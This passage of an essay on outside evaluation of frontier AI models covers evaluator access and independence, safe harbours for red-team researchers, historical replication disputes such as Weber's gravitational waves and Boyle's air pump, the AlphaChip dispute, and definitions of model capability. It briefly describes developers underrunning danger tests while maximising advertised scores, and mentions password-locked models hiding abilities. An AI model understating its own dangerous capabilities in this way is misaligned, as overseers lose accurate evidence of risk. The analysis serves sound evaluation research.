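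Wider access also takes staff time, because a company's engineers have to set up accounts, answer questions and review reports, often just before a release. Common standards would save some of the negotiation, and a single liaison could handle much of the rest. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, already sets minimum conditions for evaluators' access in outside evaluations generally. Transluce plans to use it to document the terms of its access at OpenAI.

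These costs are small for companies of this size. Security is a better reason than cost to restrict the deepest access, but it does not explain a one-week deadline for ordinary black-box tests.

### A second inner circle

Giving selected evaluators access can answer a question for them without letting other researchers check the answer. If METR ran a developer's private checkpoint in the developer's private scaffold and got the reported score, METR would know that the score was reproducible. A university group would have the word of two organisations instead of one, but still could not run the test itself.

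The value of an outside evaluation depends on the evaluator's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

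METR's November reports partly answer this objection, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and criticised its wording. But the redactions prevent readers from judging whether METR should have disagreed on more, and the developer can still revoke access whatever METR's staff do.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed a stricter standard in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other companies can copy what works, scientists with no stake in the industry can draw their own conclusions, and everyone can see which evaluators are competent. An evaluator who publishes only a verdict could be careless or too friendly to the company without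 anyone noticing.

Cotra thinks METR came close to this standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, although it did not publish its prompts or code. The Anthropic assessment, which came out six weeks after the essay, fell well short. METR had not changed its principles, but Anthropic had the right to redact the report. An evaluator may have to accept that right to see confidential evidence, so deeper access can make its report harder for outsiders to check.

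Disclosing the terms is a partial remedy. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can all tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions, so readers know which conclusions to treat with caution. Developers could also release redacted evidence once it has lost its commercial value. They usually have less reason to keep a model's token budget or scaffold secret after a year, when newer models have overtaken that model.

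### Access for other researchers

Researchers without this access mostly have to use commercial models under ordinary customer terms. A researcher testing whether a model can write an exploit looks much like an attacker, so the company may close the researcher's account or threaten legal action.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would not suspend those researchers' accounts for doing this work. Bodies such as universities could vet the researchers, so that companies could not favour people friendly to them. Longpre and colleagues think companies' own researcher access programmes are not an adequate substitute,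 because they are poorly funded, reach too few kinds of people and depend on the company's interests.

A safe harbour would reduce the risk to researchers who test commercial models, but it would not give them an unreleased checkpoint or pay for their tokens. Other researchers have proposed *structured access*, in which a special API gives approved outsiders deeper tools, such as log-probabilities and fine-tuning, while the weights stay with the company. Structured access would be most useful for testing capability claims if the company also kept old checkpoints available. A university group could then repeat a test after the developer had replaced the model, and would not have to rush to finish before a release.

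Funding such access would cost little compared with what companies plan to spend on their chosen evaluators. One percent of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years would be $2 million a year. That would pay for more than 60 tests a year on SWE-Bench Pro with AISI's large budget, at $30,000 each. If an independent body awarded the money, Anthropic would not decide who tested its models. A test that only six people can run is also hard for others to repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' report that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

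## Whose skill and resources decide what a model can do

When an outside researcher can't reproduce a developer's result, the model may lack the ability, or the researcher may have tested it badly. Scientists in other fields have often dealt with this problem by building their own equipment and checking it against something known. Outsiders can do much the same with an open-weight model, but not with one that only its developer can run. In that case, the developer has an advantage in the argument whether or not its claim is true.

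### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins developed his account of the problem from two studies of physicists. In one, he followed laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. He concluded that the skill to build one spread unpredictably, and mainly or only through people who had already built a working one. But a laboratory could at least tell when it had succeeded, because a working laser produces a powerful beam.

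The other study was about gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to be detecting about seven signals a day with large metal bars, which should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Most physicists were sceptical, partly because a universe that produced so much radiation would soon burn itself out. Six other experiments found no waves, but Weber objected to all six, and some of his critics objected to five of them.

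Physicists could not tell whether a gravitational-wave detector worked without knowing whether there were waves for it to detect, and to know that, they needed a working detector. This circle is called the experimenter's regress. A physicist who found nothing could strictly conclude only that there were no waves or that he lacked the skill to detect them. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) asks how the dispute over Weber's findings still ended around 1975. In Collins's account, the change came when the physicist Richard Garwin published an unhedged rejection of the findings and others followed. Weber and his supporters never accepted that rejection.

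Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied that experimenters can break the circle by calibration, which means giving the bar an electrical push of known energy and seeing whether the detector records it. If it records weak pushes but no waves, that is evidence against waves of similar strength, and nobody has had to assume the answer in advance. Collins objected that calibration also depends on agreement, since Weber could have denied that an electrical push acts on the bar as a gravitational wave does. His objection shows that calibration can't force a determined opponent to give in, but calibration can still provide evidence, because Weber would have had to explain why the difference mattered.

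*Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) finds common ground between the two and describes the dispute as both social and evidential. The experiments alone may not have settled it, but physicists had good reasons to trust some experimenters more than others.

In another case, failed replications were misleading. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes a two-decade dispute over sapphire, a candidate material for the mirrors of later gravitational-wave detectors. Physicists in Moscow reported that vibrations in their sapphire died away extremely slowly, and laboratories in the United States and Britain could not reproduce the figures. The Western laboratories had lacked some of the necessary skill, and they eventually matched the Moscow results. Outsiders' failures to replicate Weber's waves had been a good guide to the truth, so a failed replication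 alone does not show whether the original claim is wrong or the replicators lack skill.

### What unequal access changes

Weber's critics needed money and skill, but they didn't need his permission. Nobody can copy a closed model without its weights, and a rival company that trains a model of the same size will get a different one. Until OpenAI released its Olympiad model, only OpenAI could rerun it. In July 2025 the company said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that it did not plan to release anything with that model's mathematical ability for several months.

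Outsiders also find it harder to calibrate a scaffold. They can try it on tasks that a public model is known to solve, or on a password-locked model with a known hidden ability. These checks can expose a broken scaffold, but one that passes may still work badly with an unreleased model. Outsiders who can run the model can also try to reproduce one of the developer's other scores for it, but this check works only if the developer reported that score correctly.

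The regress hardly arises when an output is easy to judge by itself, as with a laser beam or a proof in Lean.

The air pump of the 1660s is a closer precedent for unequal access. Robert Boyle's pump removed most of the air from a glass globe so that he could do experiments inside it. Shapin and Schaffer (1985), in *Seeing and Believing*, call it the "Big Science" of its century because it was expensive and hard to operate. Boyle, an earl's son, could pay for it. Shapin and Schaffer could trace only about half a dozen pumps from the decade after its invention.

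Boyle published detailed descriptions of his air-pump experiments so that others could repeat them. But Shapin and Schaffer report in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* that nobody built his pump from the text alone. The Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens watched trials in London in spring 1661 and had his own pump by the autumn. He then found that a column of water could stay up in a tube after he had pumped out the air, although it should have fallen according to Boyle's theory. Huygens took this as a sign that his pump was better than Boyle's, and Boyle denied that the effect was real. English experimenters accepted the effect only after Huygens came to London and worked on it with Boyle's former assistant, Robert Hooke.

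Without access to the apparatus, outsiders can find a gap in the evidence but usually can't fill it. Huygens could press his case because he had a pump. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes had none, and the experimenters kept him out of their discussions. But he argued from the design of Boyle's pump that air must leak in, and Boyle soon began to rebuild it, very likely in response. Critics without access to Mythos Preview had similar success when they asked for its false-alarm rate and Anthropic later published part of the answer.

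In *Science in Action* (1987), the sociologist Bruno Latour argued that anyone who keeps doubting a laboratory's result eventually has to build a rival laboratory, and that most doubters give up because they can't afford one. For a frontier model, the rival laboratory would be another frontier developer.

Access can widen with time. *After Boyle and the Leviathan* describes how, between 1700 and 1750, instrument makers turned the air pump from an unreliable device used by a small group into one suited to public demonstrations. Later buyers of an air pump could repeat Boyle's experiments. AI models spread much faster, and within a year customers could buy a different model that matched o3-preview's performance on ARC-AGI-1. But OpenAI's customers still couldn't run o3-preview itself, so they couldn't repeat its tests.

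### Google's chip-placement method

A dispute over a Google method for designing computer chips shows what can happen when outsiders get more of what they need. The positions of a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, affect its speed, power use and wire length. In June 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could arrange these blocks in under six hours, as well as or better than human designers. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

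The method places the blocks one at a time and then scores the layout with a quick estimate called the proxy cost:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Lower scores are better, and training makes low-scoring layouts more likely. The method can also be trained on other chips before it starts on a new one, which Google calls pre-training.

Google published code in January 2022, but outsiders could run but not read two important components. A team at the University of California, San Diego, reverse-engineered them and in 2023 reported weaker results than Google's. Google's method generally did worse than human designers and simulated annealing, an old technique that tries random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps.

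Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply for Google that the San Diego team had not run the published method. Their main complaint is that the team skipped pre-training, which they compare to testing the Go-playing program AlphaGo before it had seen a game. In Google's own test on a public processor design called Ariane, the method took 48 hours without pre-training to come close to the result it reached in six hours with pre-training. They also say that the team stopped training too early on at least four designs and used outdated chip technology.

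The San Diego team had some reason to think pre-training was unnecessary because, according to a Google document from 2022, training from scratch had matched or beaten the paper's pre-trained results on Ariane. The team also said that Google's published code did not support pre-training. Goldie and colleagues reply that the code always supported it, because pre-training only means running the method on several examples.

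In August 2024 Google released a pre-trained model, so the critics could test the objection directly. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) describes the new experiments.

| | Google's 2021 paper | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 chip blocks | None | Google's released model |
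| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | Below 7 nm, according to Google | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The team still had less hardware than Google. It cites an earlier paper by Google researchers as evidence that running more collecting programs speeds up training but doesn't improve the result. It also allowed twice as many rounds of training as Google's instructions suggest. Some of the resulting proxy costs are below.

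| Design | AlphaChip without pre-training | AlphaChip with Google's pre-training | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, Google's version, 7 nm | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.750 |
| The same design, four times as large | Training failed | 0.707 | 0.693 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 1.057 | 0.970 | 0.878 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 1.044 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| MemPool Group, 45 nm | 1.280 | 1.108 | 1.175 |
| MemPool Group, 7 nm | Training failed | 1.063 | 1.139 |

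Google was right that pre-training mattered. On the two larger designs, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, it lowered the placement cost by 8 to 15% wherever training from scratch worked, so the 2023 test had understated the method. But the main finding held, because annealing still had a lower placement cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine combinations of design and technology, and on all three sizes of Google's version of Ariane.

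Annealing was also much cheaper. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues give, AlphaChip's 64-hour run on the 45 nm version of BlackParrot would cost about $2,100, while the 11-hour annealing run would cost about $36.

The proxy cost is only a rough guide to the quality of a finished chip. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, its rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.40 with final wire length, 0.32 with power, and below 0.1 with two timing measures. When the team completed the designs with commercial software, annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases. AlphaChip did better on total timing violations in five cases according to the team's table and six according to its text. Human designers beat AlphaChip overall in five of the six cases with larger designs.

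The San Diego team also had a good way to check its setup. Google had published a reference result for Ariane with a proxy cost of 0.787, and the team got 0.761 with pre-training and 0.772 without it. Nobody disputed the reference result, and using it didn't require assuming an answer to the question that was in dispute, whether AlphaChip beats the alternatives. The team's results are strong evidence that it could run Google's software properly, at least on that design.

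Outsiders still can't repeat Google's tests on its own chip designs because the designs are private. Goldie and colleagues report that three successive generations of Google's AI chips used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts. They also describe a blind internal study from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 layouts to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. They could not publish a fuller comparison because the programs' licences forbid it. A bad chip would cost Google far more than a research paper is worth, so its use of the layouts is good evidence that the method was useful, though it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats well-run annealing.

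Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own method, and Andrew Kahng, the senior author on the other side, had led work on the placement program that Google's paper claimed to beat. *Nature* investigated complaints about the original paper and upheld it in 2024, with an addendum. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the paper's claims.

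The critics have the better evidence on public designs. AlphaChip may do better on Google's own chips, which are probably more like the ones it was trained on, but outsiders would need Google's designs to check. Still, this dispute has made more progress than the one over o3-preview, because Google identified specific faults in the critics' test and released software that let the critics correct the most important one.

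### Do developers' results settle the question?

The case for giving developers the last word can be set out in four steps:

1. If a model succeeds at a task, it has the ability.
2. If a model fails, the tester may simply have failed to bring the ability out.
3. Developers are the best at bringing out their models' abilities.
4. Developers' results therefore decide what their models can do.

A model's success on a test shows an ability only if the model succeeded by doing the task. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man who separates real Ming vases from forgeries because he has memorised the label of every vase in the test. His perfect score is no evidence of how he would judge a new vase. In one of their two real cases, GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect. In the other, BERT,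 an earlier language model, scored well on deciding whether one sentence followed from another, but largely by using shortcuts, such as answering yes when the sentences shared many words. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin suggest a test that anyone who can query the model can use. The tester changes something that matters to the task and checks that the answer changes, then changes something irrelevant and checks that the answer stays the same. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", it should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. This test can miss memorised answers, because it is hard to know how much rewording is enough. A developer can search its training data for the questions, which outsiders can't do, but it has little reason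 to publicise a finding that would weaken a good score.

A model's failure may be the tester's fault, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives several ordinary ways this can happen on a single question. The model may produce an unlucky answer, the wording may be ambiguous, or the scoring software may misread a correct reply. But if a developer could blame every failure on the tester, no test could count against its claims. To make a useful objection, the developer has to name the fault and give the tester a way to fix it. Google's objection about pre-training eventually met that standard, as did OpenAI's about the two settings on ARC-AGI-3. A developer may also be right that outsiders failed because they lacked its private scaffold, but that claim remains unconfirmed until it supplies the scaffold.

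Developers have large advantages in elicitation. They know how they trained the model, can train it further, and can spend more on each task. But outsiders sometimes do better. The San Diego team beat a result that the developer had published. Huang and Yang got far more from Google's public model on the Olympiad than the standard test had, and AISLE's scanner used cheap models to find a flaw that they had missed in simpler setups, though both improved mainly on other outsiders' results. With thousands of people trying different methods on a public model, some will probably find a setup that its developer missed.

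A developer's skill also matters less if the developer has a reason not to use it fully. A high score helps a company advertise its model, but on a test for dangerous abilities it may oblige the company to add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release. The company therefore has a reason to stop looking for dangerous abilities early. It could allow 1,000 attempts per task for a benchmark chart and ten for a danger test, and report both results accurately.

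Companies don't always have an incentive to understate a model's dangerous abilities. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned about a dangerous ability, but the announcement was also very good publicity, and some critics suspected exaggeration for that reason. A company may also want to find dangers before a customer does, because an accident would be costly. So readers can't assume that every danger test errs on the low side. They can compare the number of attempts, the token budget and the scaffold in a company's danger tests with those behind its advertised scores. If the advertised setup was stronger, the company should repeat the danger tests with it.

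The four steps therefore justify a much narrower conclusion. If a developer can show that its model succeeded without memorised answers or undisclosed human help, the model can do the task in at least one setup, however many outsiders have failed. The developer has no similar authority to say what the model can't do, because it hasn't tried every setup either.

### Three meanings of "the model can do it"

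Some of these disputes continue because people use the word "can" for different things. Harding and Sharadin offer a definition adapted from philosophers' work on human abilities. In simplified form:

A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many examples of X whenever it tries.

Background conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the scaffold. A model is "trying" to do X if aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require it to have a mind. The test with the changed sums is meant to establish whether this is the case. A refusal is therefore not a failed attempt, so gpt-oss's zero on a biology test, which came entirely from refusals, would not show that it lacked the ability. Because the definition requires reliable success, a lucky guess doesn't show that a model has an ability.

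The words "some set" favor whoever can search the most setups. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, evaluators try several setups and conclude that the model lacks the ability if none works. That conclusion is too strong, because an ability that doesn't appear in ten prompts with a public scaffold may still appear with an eleventh prompt or a private scaffold.

The definition also raises the question of what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin usually treat the scaffold as part of the conditions, but they think a very complex scaffold can amount to a new model. They also think fine-tuning always produces a new model, though if a little fine-tuning is enough to produce an ability, that is indirect evidence that the old model already had it. By this standard, a developer that reports a score for a specially trained checkpoint in an elaborate private scaffold is describing a different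 system from the one it sells, so even an accurate score may be weak evidence of what the product can do.

They also distinguish a model's general ability from its ability in a particular product. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful answer, the model would still have the ability, but the product would not. Claude Fable 5 is in roughly this position on cybersecurity, though real filters are imperfect. A customer and someone who had stolen the weights could therefore give different but correct answers about what the model can do.

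The mathematician Terence Tao made a related argument in July 2025, after the Olympiad announcements. He wrote that the capability of current AI varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets and the way people report its results, although it is tempting to think a task is either within its ability or not. He used the Olympiad as an example. Contestants work against the clock with only pen and paper, and can't talk to one another or to their team leader. If they had several days, worked together and got hints from the leader, a team could score much higher without any member being better at mathematics.

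Tao's point still leaves capability a matter of fact, because a contestant's result under one set of rules is as factual as the result under another. It is a mistake to report a result without its rules or to compare results obtained under different rules.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose 100,000 people use a model for the same kind of programming task in three ways.

| How people use the model | Share of users | Tasks solved |
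|---|---|---|
| One prompt in a chat window | 90% | 4% |
| A public scaffold, up to 1 million tokens | 9% | 20% |
| A specialist's scaffold, up to 10 million tokens | 1% | 60% |

The highest success rate anyone has obtained is 60%. A typical user gets 4%, and the average across all users is 6%. With a public scaffold and a limit of a million tokens, the rate is 20%. If the developer said that the model solves most such tasks and a newspaper said that it nearly always fails, both could have good data to support their claims.

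Decisions about danger, such as whether to withhold a model, how well to protect its weights, or whether to publish them, should be based on the best result. Most users in the example could do little harm with the model, but 1,000 of them succeed 60% of the time, and attackers can copy the best method once someone describes it. People making these decisions should also allow for better scaffolds later, especially if they publish the weights, because published weights can't be taken back. For some harmful abilities, even occasional success matters. Harding and Sharadin accept that the standard of reliability should depend on the ability.

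A typical user's result is more useful to an employer choosing software, a school deciding what pupils may use, or an economist estimating how a model will affect jobs. A developer is badly placed to measure it because its staff are not typical users. Outside researchers have the advantage, since they can watch ordinary people use the product with ordinary subscriptions. Their result will go out of date as users learn better methods, so they need to repeat the measurement.

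Success within a stated budget and with stated help is the best measure for comparing models, tracking progress, and writing contracts or laws. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to make this measure precise. For a fixed budget, let P be the model's probability of solving a task. The task counts as practically impossible if P is almost zero and as reliably solvable if P is above a chosen threshold, δ. Between the two are tasks that the model solves sometimes. A task that the model solves 60% of the time is reliably solvable if δ is 50%, but not if δ is 90%. The threshold should depend on how serious an error would be.

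The budget is easier to standardise than the scaffold. Harding and Sharadin argue that giving every model the same prompts and settings is not necessarily fair, because models need different conditions to do their best. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one scaffold for all their models. A common scaffold is better for a researcher who wants to know how much the models themselves have improved. If a buyer wants to know which system gives the best results for $10 a task, the evaluator could instead fix the cost and let each developer choose its own scaffold.

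Regulators need to decide which of the three they mean before they set a threshold. Suppose a law applied to any model that "can" complete a simulated attack on a company network. A developer could test its model with a small budget and report that it failed, and an outside group could later succeed with a better scaffold and a hundred attempts. The law could prevent a dispute over which result counts by specifying the simulation, the budget, the tools, the number of attempts and the minimum success rate. It could also require a new test when someone publishes a better method.
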